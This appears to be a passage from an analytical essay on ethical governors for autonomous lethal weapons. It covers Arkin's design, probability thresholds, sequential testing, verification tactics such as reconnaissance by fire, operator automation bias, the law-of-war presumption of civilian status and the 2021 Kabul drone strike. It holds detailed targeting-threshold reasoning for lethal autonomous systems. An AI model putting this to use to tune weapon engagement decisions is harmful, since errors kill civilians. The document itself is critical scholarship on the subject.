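□ (ETHAN selects plan p, and p violates a principle → every other available plan is worse than p under the policy)

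"Violates" here refers to the planner's labels. If the planner labels a plan "lands in an empty field" and the field is full of children, ETHAN can select that plan and the property still holds. The proof establishes only that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, which may be false. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge this limit and recommend an architecture in which an "ethical arbiter" reasons over evidence from several specialised components, partly because engineers can then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

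Such a proof would still have been useful for Arkin's governor. It would have shown that, in every reachable state, a command to fire passes only if the target is discriminated, no active prohibition is true and at least one obligation is true. The model checker would have needed to represent the lethality permitter, the gate in front of the weapon, so an engineer would have had to decide whether it starts open or shut. If it started open, the checker would have returned a run in which the weapon fires at a target that failed the discrimination test. A computer could easily examine the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no assertions.

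Proving the governor correct would not have identified the farm workers with hoes. If the assertions behind an attack are jointly true with probability 0.857, a perfectly verified governor's guarantee covers 85.7% of such attacks, and more work on the proof cannot raise that number.

Verification also pushes designers towards yes-or-no facts. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions, scores them on factors such as how close a human would come to danger, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum. Dennis and Fisher report that they and Winfield converted this numerical scoring into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it, so that they could verify the system. The logical version is easier to check, but a designer who makes this change has to work out what the numerical scores contributed.

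### Keeping the probabilities until the end

A governor can avoid most of these problems by rounding once, after it has applied the rules, instead of rounding every input first. The simplest way is to cap the total chance that an attack breaks any prohibition. Suppose the cap is 5% and three prohibitions are relevant. If the chances that they apply add up to no more than 5%, the cap holds however the errors are related. Splitting the 5% equally allows 1.67% for each prohibition, so the governor needs to be about 98.33% sure that each one does not apply. Assuming the errors are independent would lower this only to about 98.30%, which is too small a difference to justify the assumption.

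An equal split can block attacks that the cap would allow, though. Suppose the chance that the target is not a combatant is 4%, the chance that it is outside the zone is 0.3%, and the chance that it is too close to a hospital is 0.5%. The total of 4.8% is within the cap, but the first figure exceeds its individual limit of 1.67%. A commander may not want to accept a higher chance of killing the wrong people just because the navigation is precise. In that case, the governor needs a separate limit on the chance of misidentification, set below the cap, as well as the cap itself.

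Adding up the chances also overstates the risk when errors overlap. If all the errors come from one fault that makes three statements false together, the true risk may be 2% while the sum is 6%. To account for overlap, the software can generate several thousand possible situations that fit the evidence, apply the ordinary yes-or-no rules to each, and count how often the proposed attack breaks one. In the street with the field hospital, the hospital's location would vary between simulated situations, and a bomb that damages ten buildings would hit it in about 20% of the simulations. The governor would block the attack even though no single building is likely to be the hospital. With 10,000 simulated situations and a true risk of 5%, the estimate would usually be within 0.4 percentage points. If the true risk were near a cap of 0.1%, the attack would break a rule in about ten situations, but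 the count could easily be six or fourteen, so stricter caps need more simulations.

Probabilistic logic does the calculation exactly. An engineer writes the rules as a logic program and attaches a probability to each basic statement, and the software computes the probability of whatever follows. In the worst case the software has to consider every combination of true and false, about a million for 20 uncertain statements and a trillion for 40, but it can often take shortcuts. If nobody has measured how the errors are related, some versions return a range of probabilities. For the three statements at 0.95 the range is 0.85 to 0.95, and a governor designed to be cautious would use the lower end.

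Neither method covers what happens over time, but probabilistic model checking does. An ordinary model checker can show that a governor might fire at a harmless truck, but that is true of any governor whose sensors make mistakes. A probabilistic one takes a model with a probability on each transition and calculates how likely the bad outcome is, so an engineer can test a requirement such as "the chance of a wrongful engagement during the mission is at most 1%". For the harmless truck whose noisy score had a 63% chance of crossing the threshold during a hundred cycles, requiring two high scores in a row would cut that chance to about 1%. An engineer can work out this case by hand, but not one with several sensors, a moving target and a link that sometimes fails.

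Checking a fixed governor against a finite model of the world is computationally manageable. Finding the best possible governor for a weapon that has access only to sensor readings, not the true situation, is far harder. Twenty yes-or-no assertions have about a million combinations, but if each becomes a score with 1,000 possible values, there are 10^60, and the engineer has to simplify the model before checking it. Any result then depends on that simplification and on measured error rates.

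Dennis and Fisher give good reasons to worry about explanation and speed. They observe that most of the systems they surveyed had to compromise on reasoning in real time. They also warn against the temptation to replace ethical rules with numerical optimisation over several goals, because this makes systems harder to verify and their decisions harder for people to understand. They note that people put up with a satellite navigation system that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept this from a system that has violated their privacy. People must be even less willing to accept unexplained decisions from a weapon.

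The warning is a strong argument against a governor that combines everything into a single score, but a weaker one against a cap, because the rules remain separate and readable. A log entry could read "blocked: 5.6% total risk, of which 4.1% identity, 1.2% hospital, 0.3% zone", and an officer who read it would learn what to investigate next. The yes-or-no entry, "discriminated, in zone, no hospital near", is shorter but omits the fact that one of the three was barely good enough. Dennis and Fisher's own architecture allows for this, since they suggest that the evidence passed to the arbiter could include its certainty, the severity of the outcome and who is affected.

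The two designs differ least in testing. A yes-or-no rule-checker is easy to test exhaustively, but its thresholds are meaningful only if the scores are calibrated, so it needs the same sensor trials as a design that keeps the probabilities. Testing the combined result can even take fewer cases than testing each statement separately. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of permitted attacks break a rule, a tester needs 59 independent cases without an error, whereas showing that each of three statements is wrong at most 1.67% of the time takes 179 error-free cases per statement.

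Some statements will have no such trials behind them. Nobody has a large, realistic set of examples of people surrendering to drones, so the chance that a man on the ground has surrendered would be a guess. Adding that guess to two measured figures would make the total look more exact than it is. A designer could deliberately set a high figure for surrender, which would use up much of the cap and stop many lawful attacks, or leave surrender out of the total and send every doubtful case to a human operator.

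## What the weapon does when it is not certain enough

Arkin's 2007 report sets out a three-way rule. If the certainty score λ is above the threshold τ, the robot may use lethal force, provided the other rules allow it. If λ is just below τ, the robot investigates further. If λ is well below τ, the robot disengages and continues its mission.

This rule needs a second, lower cutoff to separate "just below" τ from "well below" it. If τ is 0.95 and the lower cutoff is 0.50, a drone keeps following a truck that scores 0.85 and ignores one that scores 0.30. The prototype's published algorithm has no branch for investigating.

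The 2007 report lists several tactics for raising λ. The robot can move closer, expose itself to risk, brandish a weapon, or use reconnaissance by fire, which means shooting at a suspected position to see whether anyone shoots back. Some of these would be reckless for a soldier, but Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a commander can use a robot "in a self-sacrificing manner".

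### The price of another look

In his 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, the IBM computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should withhold a decision. For example, a machine that reads printed characters can pass an unclear one to a clerk. Chow's rule is to accept the most probable answer only if its probability is at least 1 − t, where t is the penalty for withholding divided by the penalty for an error. If an error is ten times as bad as asking the clerk, t is 0.1 and the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

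A weapon can make two errors with very different costs, which gives the rule two cutoffs. Suppose a wrongful engagement costs 100 units, a missed engagement costs 5, and another look costs 1, including the mistakes the weapon may still make afterwards. If p is the probability that the target is a combatant, the expected costs are:

- engage: 100 × (1 − p)
- leave: 5 × p
- look again: 1

Engaging has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.99, and leaving has the lowest when p is below 0.20. Between those values, the weapon should look again. This is Arkin's three-way rule, with the lower cutoff derived from expected losses instead of picked by hand.

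The upper cutoff also depends on the penalty for looking again. If that penalty is 3 units because the drone is short of fuel, the weapon should engage above 0.97 and leave below 0.60. Above about 4.8 units, looking again is never worthwhile, and a single cutoff of 0.952 remains. So a drone that can circle for hours with little penalty should have a higher τ than a missile that has seconds to decide. An officer who copies τ from the missile to the drone loses some of the protection that the drone's endurance could have provided.

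Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities and treats the value of another look as known. But a second look through a dusty lens adds no information, whatever the value of λ. The rule for deciding whether to keep looking must therefore account for what each look reveals.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US military wanted to inspect supplies without testing more items than necessary. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a sequential test for this. An inspector checks one item at a time and stops as soon as the results are clear enough to accept or reject the supplies.

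For a weapon, the designer first chooses two error limits. Suppose it may engage at most 1% of the noncombatants it examines and miss at most 10% of the combatants. The software keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and which it multiplies by the ratio for each new report. Wald's approximate stopping points are:

- engage when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 90
- leave when the ratio falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.10

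With the detector from the town example, an alert multiplies the ratio by 19 and a look without one divides it by 19.

| Reports so far | Likelihood ratio | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 19 | Looks again |
| Two positives | 361 | Engages |
| One negative | 0.05 | Leaves |
| One positive, then one negative | 1 | Looks again, back at the start |

The weapon needs two positive reports to engage, and a negative first report ends the test without an engagement. Each report changes the ratio by a factor of 19, so the ratio overshoots both stopping points and the error rates are below the limits. If the reports are independent, the weapon engages about 0.26% of noncombatants and misses about 5% of combatants.

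Wald's test also saves time. It needs an average of 1.1 looks for a noncombatant and about two for a combatant. A rule that always took two looks and engaged only if both were positive would satisfy the same limits, engaging 0.25% of noncombatants and missing just under 10% of combatants, but it would take nearly twice as many looks at noncombatants.

A more important advantage of accumulating evidence is that negative reports count too. The harmless truck with the noisy score was in danger because the governor ignored its many low scores and acted on a single high one, so watching longer increased the risk. If the software multiplies the ratios correctly, a noncombatant's chance of ever reaching a combined ratio of 90 is at most one in 90, however long the drone watches. For this detector the chance is one in 361, even if the designer removes the lower stopping point.

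Wald's limits do not account for the base rate. They cap the share of noncombatants that the weapon attacks, which differs from the share of its attacks that hit noncombatants. In the town of 980 noncombatants and 20 combatants, a weapon that erred as often as both limits allow would attack about 10 noncombatants and 18 combatants, so more than a third of its attacks would be wrongful. With this detector the figure would be about 12%. To bring it below 1%, the software could start from the town's odds of 1 to 49, which means waiting until positive reports outnumber negative ones by three.

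The test has no deadline. Conflicting reports can keep cancelling each other out while the truck drives away or the drone runs low on fuel. The designer has to add a time limit and decide what happens when it expires. If the governor requires proof before firing, the robot should leave. The calculation is also valid only if the reports are independent, and successive images from one camera are not, so what the robot does between looks matters at least as much as how many looks it takes.

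### Watching and moving closer

The mildest tactic is to stay back and watch. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its procedures to reduce the risk to civilians. One change was to use intelligence and reconnaissance to learn the "pattern of life" in an area, meaning what civilians there normally did. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, reports that the available data suggest such measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions.

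This is encouraging, but the force changed several things at once, so the figures don't show how much of the effect came from watching. A baseline helps a governor estimate likelihood ratios. If men carry long objects along a road every morning at six, the objects are probably tools, and the likelihood ratio for "carries a long object at six" should be close to 1. A drone that arrived five minutes ago can't estimate that ratio.

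Moving closer improves the picture. At half the distance, a camera has twice as many pixels across a man's hands, which may be enough to tell a hoe from a rifle. A new angle can also remove an error that every image from the old angle shared. Arkin's argument about self-sacrifice is strongest here, because the robot takes the risk by coming within range of ground fire. But the argument depends on commanders accepting the loss of the robot. An air force with a small fleet of expensive drones may order them to stay high, as the gunship crew at Kunduz stayed far out to avoid a threat from the ground. The weapon then can't use the tactic that justified holding it to a stricter standard than a soldier.

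### Provoking a reaction

Brandishing a weapon works differently because it makes the target react. Suppose the drone drops low over a man in a field and points its gun at him. If he raises his hands, the robot may not attack him even if he is a soldier, so no one needs to establish who he is. If he runs, the governor has new evidence, but it may not show whether he is a soldier.

Suppose that when an aircraft passes at its normal height, 50% of combatants and 5% of civilians run for cover. Running then has a likelihood ratio of 10. When the aircraft dives at people with its gun pointed at them, perhaps 60% of combatants and 50% of civilians run, so the ratio falls to 1.2. A governor that still uses 10 will count a frightened civilian's running as strong evidence that he is a combatant. If the probability that a man is a combatant was 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) before he ran, the governor will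 raise it to 0.976, above a threshold τ of 0.95, when it should raise it only to 0.83.

A rifle is ambiguous in the same way. A shepherd or a shopkeeper may own one and pick it up when an armed robot comes at him, and under the rules, the raised rifle may then count as hostile intent. The software would have to record that the robot caused the reaction and use error rates measured under the same provocation. Engineers probably couldn't measure those rates, because volunteers who know that the robot is harmless won't behave like frightened villagers, and running the experiment on real villagers would be unethical.

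Reconnaissance by fire uses potentially lethal force to find out whether the robot may use lethal force. Arkin cautions in his report that the tactic can cause collateral casualties. This caution deserves more weight than a caveat usually gets, because those casualties may never appear in the governor's record of mistakes. Suppose a robot fires 1,000 probing bursts, each near a different person in the middle band. If 800 of those people are noncombatants and one burst in 200 hits the person, the robot shoots four noncombatants, none of whom scored above τ, the certainty threshold for lethal force.

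Firing to provoke return fire also produces poor evidence. Disciplined soldiers hold their fire, so silence barely lowers the probability that they are there, while an armed householder who believes he is under attack may shoot back. The tactic also can't pass the discrimination test in the published algorithm. A programmer could include it only by labelling the burst as something other than an engagement. A governor should therefore check any action that could kill, whatever its label, which rules out firing to raise λ.

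### Evidence that goes out of date

Every tactic takes time, and the earlier evidence gets older in the meantime. The last delay is the weapon's flight. If a bomb takes 30 seconds to fall, a person on foot can cover 40 metres before it lands, and a truck at 50 kilometres an hour can cover about 400. Guidance can keep the bomb on the truck, but other people can still enter the blast area, and the collateral damage estimate made at release does not count them. If someone walks in once every five minutes on average, the chance that at least one person does so during those 30 seconds is about 10%.

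The drone can also lose track of which vehicle it had identified. Suppose it has put the probability that a truck carries soldiers at 0.99 and follows the truck under a bridge, where a similar one is parked. One truck comes out. If the tracking software can't tell which one it is, and 2% of trucks in the area carry soldiers, the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.02, or about 0.5. A program that assumes it is the same truck will fire as if the probability were still 0.99. More images of the truck's roof won't help unless they show which truck it is.

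Some statements go out of date faster than others. A vehicle identified as a tank will still be a tank an hour later, but a man who was fighting may surrender within seconds, and a building that was empty at noon may be full of families by evening. Recomputing the assertions in every cycle keeps the governor from relying on old conclusions, but it doesn't help when the input itself is an old intelligence report. The blackboard would need a timestamp on every input and an expiry time for each kind of statement, after which the governor would treat the statement as unproved.

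It would be better for the governor to compare τ with the probability that the statement will be true at impact. If a target has a score of 0.96 now and a 3% chance of surrendering or being replaced by someone else before the missile arrives, that probability is about 0.93. With τ at 0.95, the robot should wait or use a faster missile. Crews can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile into empty ground after launch, and a governor could keep checking for as long as the missile could still be diverted. Arkin's algorithm has no step for aborting an attack after launch.

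### Asking a person

The last of the weapon's four options is to refer the target to a human operator rather than engage it, investigate it or leave it alone. Referral helps only if the operator has information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

Much of the contact with the operator in Arkin's design comes before the mission, when a component presented in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) advises the operator. During the mission, the prototype reports which rule blocked an attack. When a target merely fails the discrimination test, no rule has blocked the attack, so these reports don't help. Nothing in the published design requires the operator to see λ, τ, the age of the evidence, or the second most likely explanation of the picture. An operator shown only "Possible combatant, 0.85" is encouraged to say yes and would have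 more to check if the message read "Nine people with long objects; rifles 0.85, farm tools 0.15; last clear image four minutes ago."

Several experiments have tested how well an operator can check the machine's judgement, with discouraging results. One was reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, including Alan Wagner, who had worked on Arkin's project. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to say which it had been. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement most of the time. About 70% of their first answers were correct, but after the robot's advice the figure was about 50%.

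The participants weren't drone crews, and testing their memory of pictures shown for under a second probably made them unusually easy to sway. Still, the result undermines the popular remedy of having the operator decide before seeing the machine's output, because these participants decided first and still deferred to the machine. A safer procedure would lock in the operator's first answer and let the weapon fire only if both that answer and the machine's output favor firing.

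In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, to identify aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make operators worse at this job before further training makes them better.

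Displaying the machine's certainty may not improve people's decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed its predictions more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. Their decisions did not become more accurate, because they knew little about these cases that the model didn't. A score that is high but wrong, like the one for the hoes, would do more harm if it were displayed.

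*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the system, and worse than the system alone when the system outperformed people. Few of these experiments resemble targeting, but the pattern suggests that the weapon should refer a decision when the operator has information it lacks. An operator who knows that a wedding is taking place in the village adds a great deal, while one who only sees the same blurred image adds almost nothing.

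An operator's approval can therefore enter the calculation like any other report. In the town of 1,000, the detector raises 68 alerts on a first look, 49 of them false. Suppose the weapon refers all 68 to an operator who judges combatants and noncombatants correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the detector's. She approves attacks on about 17 combatants and 5 noncombatants, so 22% of the approved attacks are wrongful. Now suppose she accepts the detector's label without checking in half the cases and judges the rest as before. Her signature in the log looks the same, but she approves attacks on about 18 combatants and 27 noncombatants, so 60% are wrongful.

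Arkin describes "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and mentions it as a possible factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He counts it as an advantage of robots that they need not have this weakness. The weakness is also a reason to refer uncertain cases to an operator early, before time runs short. CNA argues that human control over autonomous weapons works best across the whole targeting process. An operator who has followed a truck for an hour is better able to question how the weapon has labeled it than one who first sees the label with ten seconds to answer.

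Referring a decision to an operator takes time, so her approval should expire. If she needs two minutes, the governor has to test the target again when her answer arrives, because the people in a targeted truck may have climbed out. If she doesn't answer, or the link fails, the weapon should hold fire. If it were designed to attack unless someone objected in time, it could attack because a radio message was lost.

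## What the law of war requires in cases of doubt

A governor that holds fire on a target it can't classify is following a rule that predates armed robots. The law of war governs how attackers must treat a person whose status is in doubt, and it requires them to check before they attack. It doesn't specify how sure they must be, which a programmer needs to know to set the threshold τ.

### The treaty rules

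The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, so the treaty's rules bind American forces only where they are also customary law, the unwritten law that states follow out of a sense of obligation.

Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

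The rule on objects is narrower than the rule on people. Soldiers and civilians both use trucks, so a truck may not be "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and Article 52(3) may not protect it. Article 50(1) still protects the people inside any vehicle. A governor that classifies only the vehicle could therefore fail to apply Article 50(1), the more important rule.

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross edition) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective without special protection. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, has special protection, or cannot be attacked without excessive civilian harm.

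The duty to verify continues after a target's score reaches the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.95, a truck scores 0.96, and the drone has three hours of fuel and a second camera it hasn't used. The truck passes under Arkin's formula, but Article 57 would probably require the people in charge to use the second camera first. The United Kingdom's declarations, printed in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. So the same score could be enough for a missile with ten seconds left but too low for a drone that can wait. To follow this rule, a governor would need a list of the checks it could still make.

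The UK also declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, the duty ends at launch. But Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. If a missile can be steered away but its governor has no step for aborting, the armed force has given up a precaution that the hardware allowed. A lawyer could argue that this choice breaks the rule even if no one could have stopped the missile after launch.

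### How much doubt counts

Read literally, Article 50(1) protects a person whenever there is any doubt. This would set the threshold τ at 1, so the weapon would never fire. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law is less strict. It calls for a careful assessment of whether there are sufficient indications to warrant an attack, and rules out automatically attacking anyone who merely looks dubious. It remains unsettled how many indications are sufficient.

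The UK reads the rule more loosely, limiting it to "substantial doubt still remaining" after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them from all sources. A governor following this reading would therefore consider only the doubt left in the final score, after combining all reports. But "substantial" is no easier to code than "doubt". An officer who considers a 10% chance of killing a civilian substantial would set τ above 0.90, while one who considers only an even chance substantial would accept a τ of 0.51.

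The same declaration adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. That duty gives less support to a low threshold for an unmanned weapon because, as Arkin argues, a robot doesn't need to protect itself. But when the drone is covering a patrol under fire, the duty to protect troops again supports a low threshold.

The best-known judicial test comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried Stanislav Galić, the commander of the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo, for a campaign of sniping and shelling. In its 2003 judgment, the trial chamber held that no one may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available to him, that the person is a combatant. The relevant factors it listed included clothing, activity, age and sex. For a conviction,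 the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

An engineer should be careful about copying a threshold from the test for conviction. Where reasonable people could disagree about the evidence, the court acquits, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A threshold based on that test might be strict enough to avoid a war crime but not to comply with Article 50(1). The phrase "reasonable to believe" also does not transfer directly to λ. The nearest equivalent is whether a reasonable officer would believe that the people in the truck were soldiers, given the score and what tests had shown about the scores' reliability.

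### The American presumption of civilian status

The first edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, published in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), published for the American Society of International Law, gives the department's reasons, which were that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and discourage defenders from keeping their forces apart from civilians. Critics replied that the presumption was widely recognised as customary law and that department officials had apparently misread the status of the Protocol's rules.

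The US Department of Defense reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but noted that the Manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the US government as a whole.

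Despite the presumption, commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. The Manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage the commander expects. Under the Manual, "mere speculation" is not enough, for example when the commander knows only that a man is of military age.

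For a governor, this means treating a person as a civilian by default when there is no evidence. Arkin's design already does this, but it would do so whether the certainty threshold τ were 0.51 or 0.99.

A lawyer who had advised on targeting decisions makes the same complaint in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, on the West Point law blog Articles of War. He writes that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so it would be unthinkable to tell a commander to presume civilian status without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. He adds that every military practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change. That sample is informal and he opposes the change himself, but his complaint is sound. It applies even more to a programmer, who can't leave the degree of certainty to a commander's judgement in the moment.

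Others objected to the presumption itself. Dunlap (2023) argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that it could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, expected little change in practice, but confusion about how to implement the new text. Voss's view fits the wording better, because a commander with some evidence and some doubt can still attack. The presumption therefore matters most when there is almost no evidence.

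The example of the man of military age is relevant to scores that come mainly from the base rate. In a district where 95% of such men are fighters, each man could correctly score 0.95, but age and sex alone would still be insufficient. Yet the Manual also allows commanders to consider intelligence estimates of where enemy forces are, which are evidence about a place more than about a person. The Manual doesn't settle how much of a score may come from the base rate.

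The revised Manual is more concrete about verification. Its examples include checking no-strike lists (the step that failed at Kunduz), reviewing the reliability of the information behind a target, and sending communications meant to draw a reaction, such as ordering a ship to stop. Such an order is a better way to raise λ than pointing a gun at a farmer, because the crew learns from it which response is safe. However, a crew may still fail to stop because its radio is broken.

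A web search in autumn 2026 found no report that the presumption had since been revised, though the search may have missed one. The institutions around it have changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams" that worked to limit civilian harm. The presumption depends on a commander's good faith and judgement, so it may offer less protection when fewer people can question that judgement.

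### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Rules of engagement can require more certainty than the law does. An American card issued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "positive identification" before a soldier fired, defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who didn't have it was to contact the next higher commander. Arkin's 2009 algorithm left out any such instruction for uncertain targets.

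Current American rules of engagement are largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether this definition still applies everywhere. The Pentagon also hasn't published its current joint targeting doctrine, which sets the military's general procedures for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026, but only the outdated 2018 version is public. The revision envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

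US counterterrorism policy has used a stricter standard, "near certainty". In 2013 President Obama issued guidance on strikes against terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". Before a lethal strike, officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that no noncombatants would be injured or killed. Because the guidance was policy, a president could change it without changing the law.

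The first Trump administration replaced the guidance in 2017 with rules that allowed looser standards, and President Biden restored the near-certainty standard in 2022. In February 2025 CBS News reported that the second Trump administration had eased the limits on strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. The wording now in force is not public. A governor programmed for near certainty in 2013 might therefore have needed a new τ three times in twelve years, although the treaty had not changed.

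### From words to a number

Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that people discussing the law tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold at which the attacker is "certain enough". The threshold τ works the same way. Schmitt and Schauss propose a framework for thinking about how uncertainty interacts with the rules on targeting.

Intelligence agencies have long tried to attach numbers to such words. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

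Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, now gives a range for each term:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

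"Near certainty" resembles the phrase in the last row, so an engineer might set its threshold between 0.95 and 0.99. The error rate at 0.95 is five times the rate at 0.99. The 2013 guidance also required near certainty about two things. If each has a probability of 0.95, the chance that both are true could be as low as 0.90, which is only "very likely" on this scale.

The scale does not include "reasonable certainty." If it is weaker than near certainty, it presumably belongs below 95%, but the directive does not specify how far below, so one officer could read it as 90% and another as 70%.

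The directive applies to intelligence reports and does not authorise attacks. It requires analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement, and not to combine the two in one sentence. An analyst can report that something is likely and explain elsewhere that the sources are poor. The pair (p, λ) in Arkin's governor has no separate term for confidence in the judgement.

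No treaty, military manual or public rule of engagement is known to give a percentage for how certain an attacker must be about a target, though secret rules may contain one. The Protocol, the British declarations and the 2013 guidance give no figure, and the American Manual expressly rejects a fixed standard.

A single figure would also fit badly with the factors in the Manual. If a wrongful engagement counts as 100 units of harm and a missed one as 5, as assumed earlier, a weapon that can't look again should engage above a certainty of 0.952. If the truck may be carrying a bomb towards a crowd and a missed engagement counts as 50, the cutoff falls to 0.67. The Manual allows something like this, because under it military advantage can affect how much certainty is reasonable. Articles 50(1) and 52(3) contain no such exception. The Protocol requires military advantage to be weighed against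 harm to bystanders, but that is a separate question from whether the target is a civilian. A lawyer who reads the treaty closely could therefore reject the lower cutoff, whatever its moral merits.

An armed force can still choose a number for a particular operation as its own reading of the legal standard, but it then has to show that the scores are reliable. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) makes a similar point about human analysts, arguing that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the sources, data and methods behind it. A τ of 0.95 applied to tested scores may satisfy the law better than a τ of 0.99 applied to untested ones.

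### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. American forces had followed the car for about eight hours. They had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla in another attack, and they saw the car stop at a compound they linked to the group and men load containers into the car. Commanders concluded with reasonable certainty that the car was a lawful target.

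On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military had followed its procedures correctly and called the attack "a righteous strike". Officials pointed to a second explosion as a sign that the car had held a bomb. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and reporters found that he had been loading containers of water. The second explosion probably came from a gas tank.

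The intelligence about the Corolla was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the model is so common in Kabul. If the report was true and the city had 20,000 white Corollas, the odds that a given one was the attacker's were about 1 to 20,000. To raise the probability to 0.95, the other evidence would have needed a combined likelihood ratio of about 380,000. A stop at a suspect compound might contribute a lot if analysts were right about the compound. Loading containers would contribute little, because people in Kabul carry water by car.

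Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Once the team had decided that the car was suspicious, they interpreted the driver's ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. As at Kunduz, they watched for hours without checking whether their first judgment was correct.

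The strike shows that commanders can sincerely declare the standard of reasonable certainty met when the evidence is poor. A numerical threshold would not have prevented this if the same people had estimated the probability in the same way, without asking how many innocent drivers would have produced the same observations that day. One strike can't show how often reasonable certainty is wrong, since even a standard that was right 95% of the time would produce mistakes. Estimating the error rate would require the results of all the strikes that met the standard, including those that no reporter investigated.

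The case also shows the risk of lowering the threshold when a missed engagement would do serious harm. The team feared a second bomb at a crowded airport, which made a strike seem more urgent and left less time to check the evidence. A governor with a sliding τ would accept weaker evidence when that evidence was most likely to be unreliable.

### Judging a decision on the information available

Said could find that the strike killed only civilians yet broke no law, because the law of war judges an attacker by the information available when he decides. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were pursuing him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the facts, as they had appeared to him, could justify his decision.

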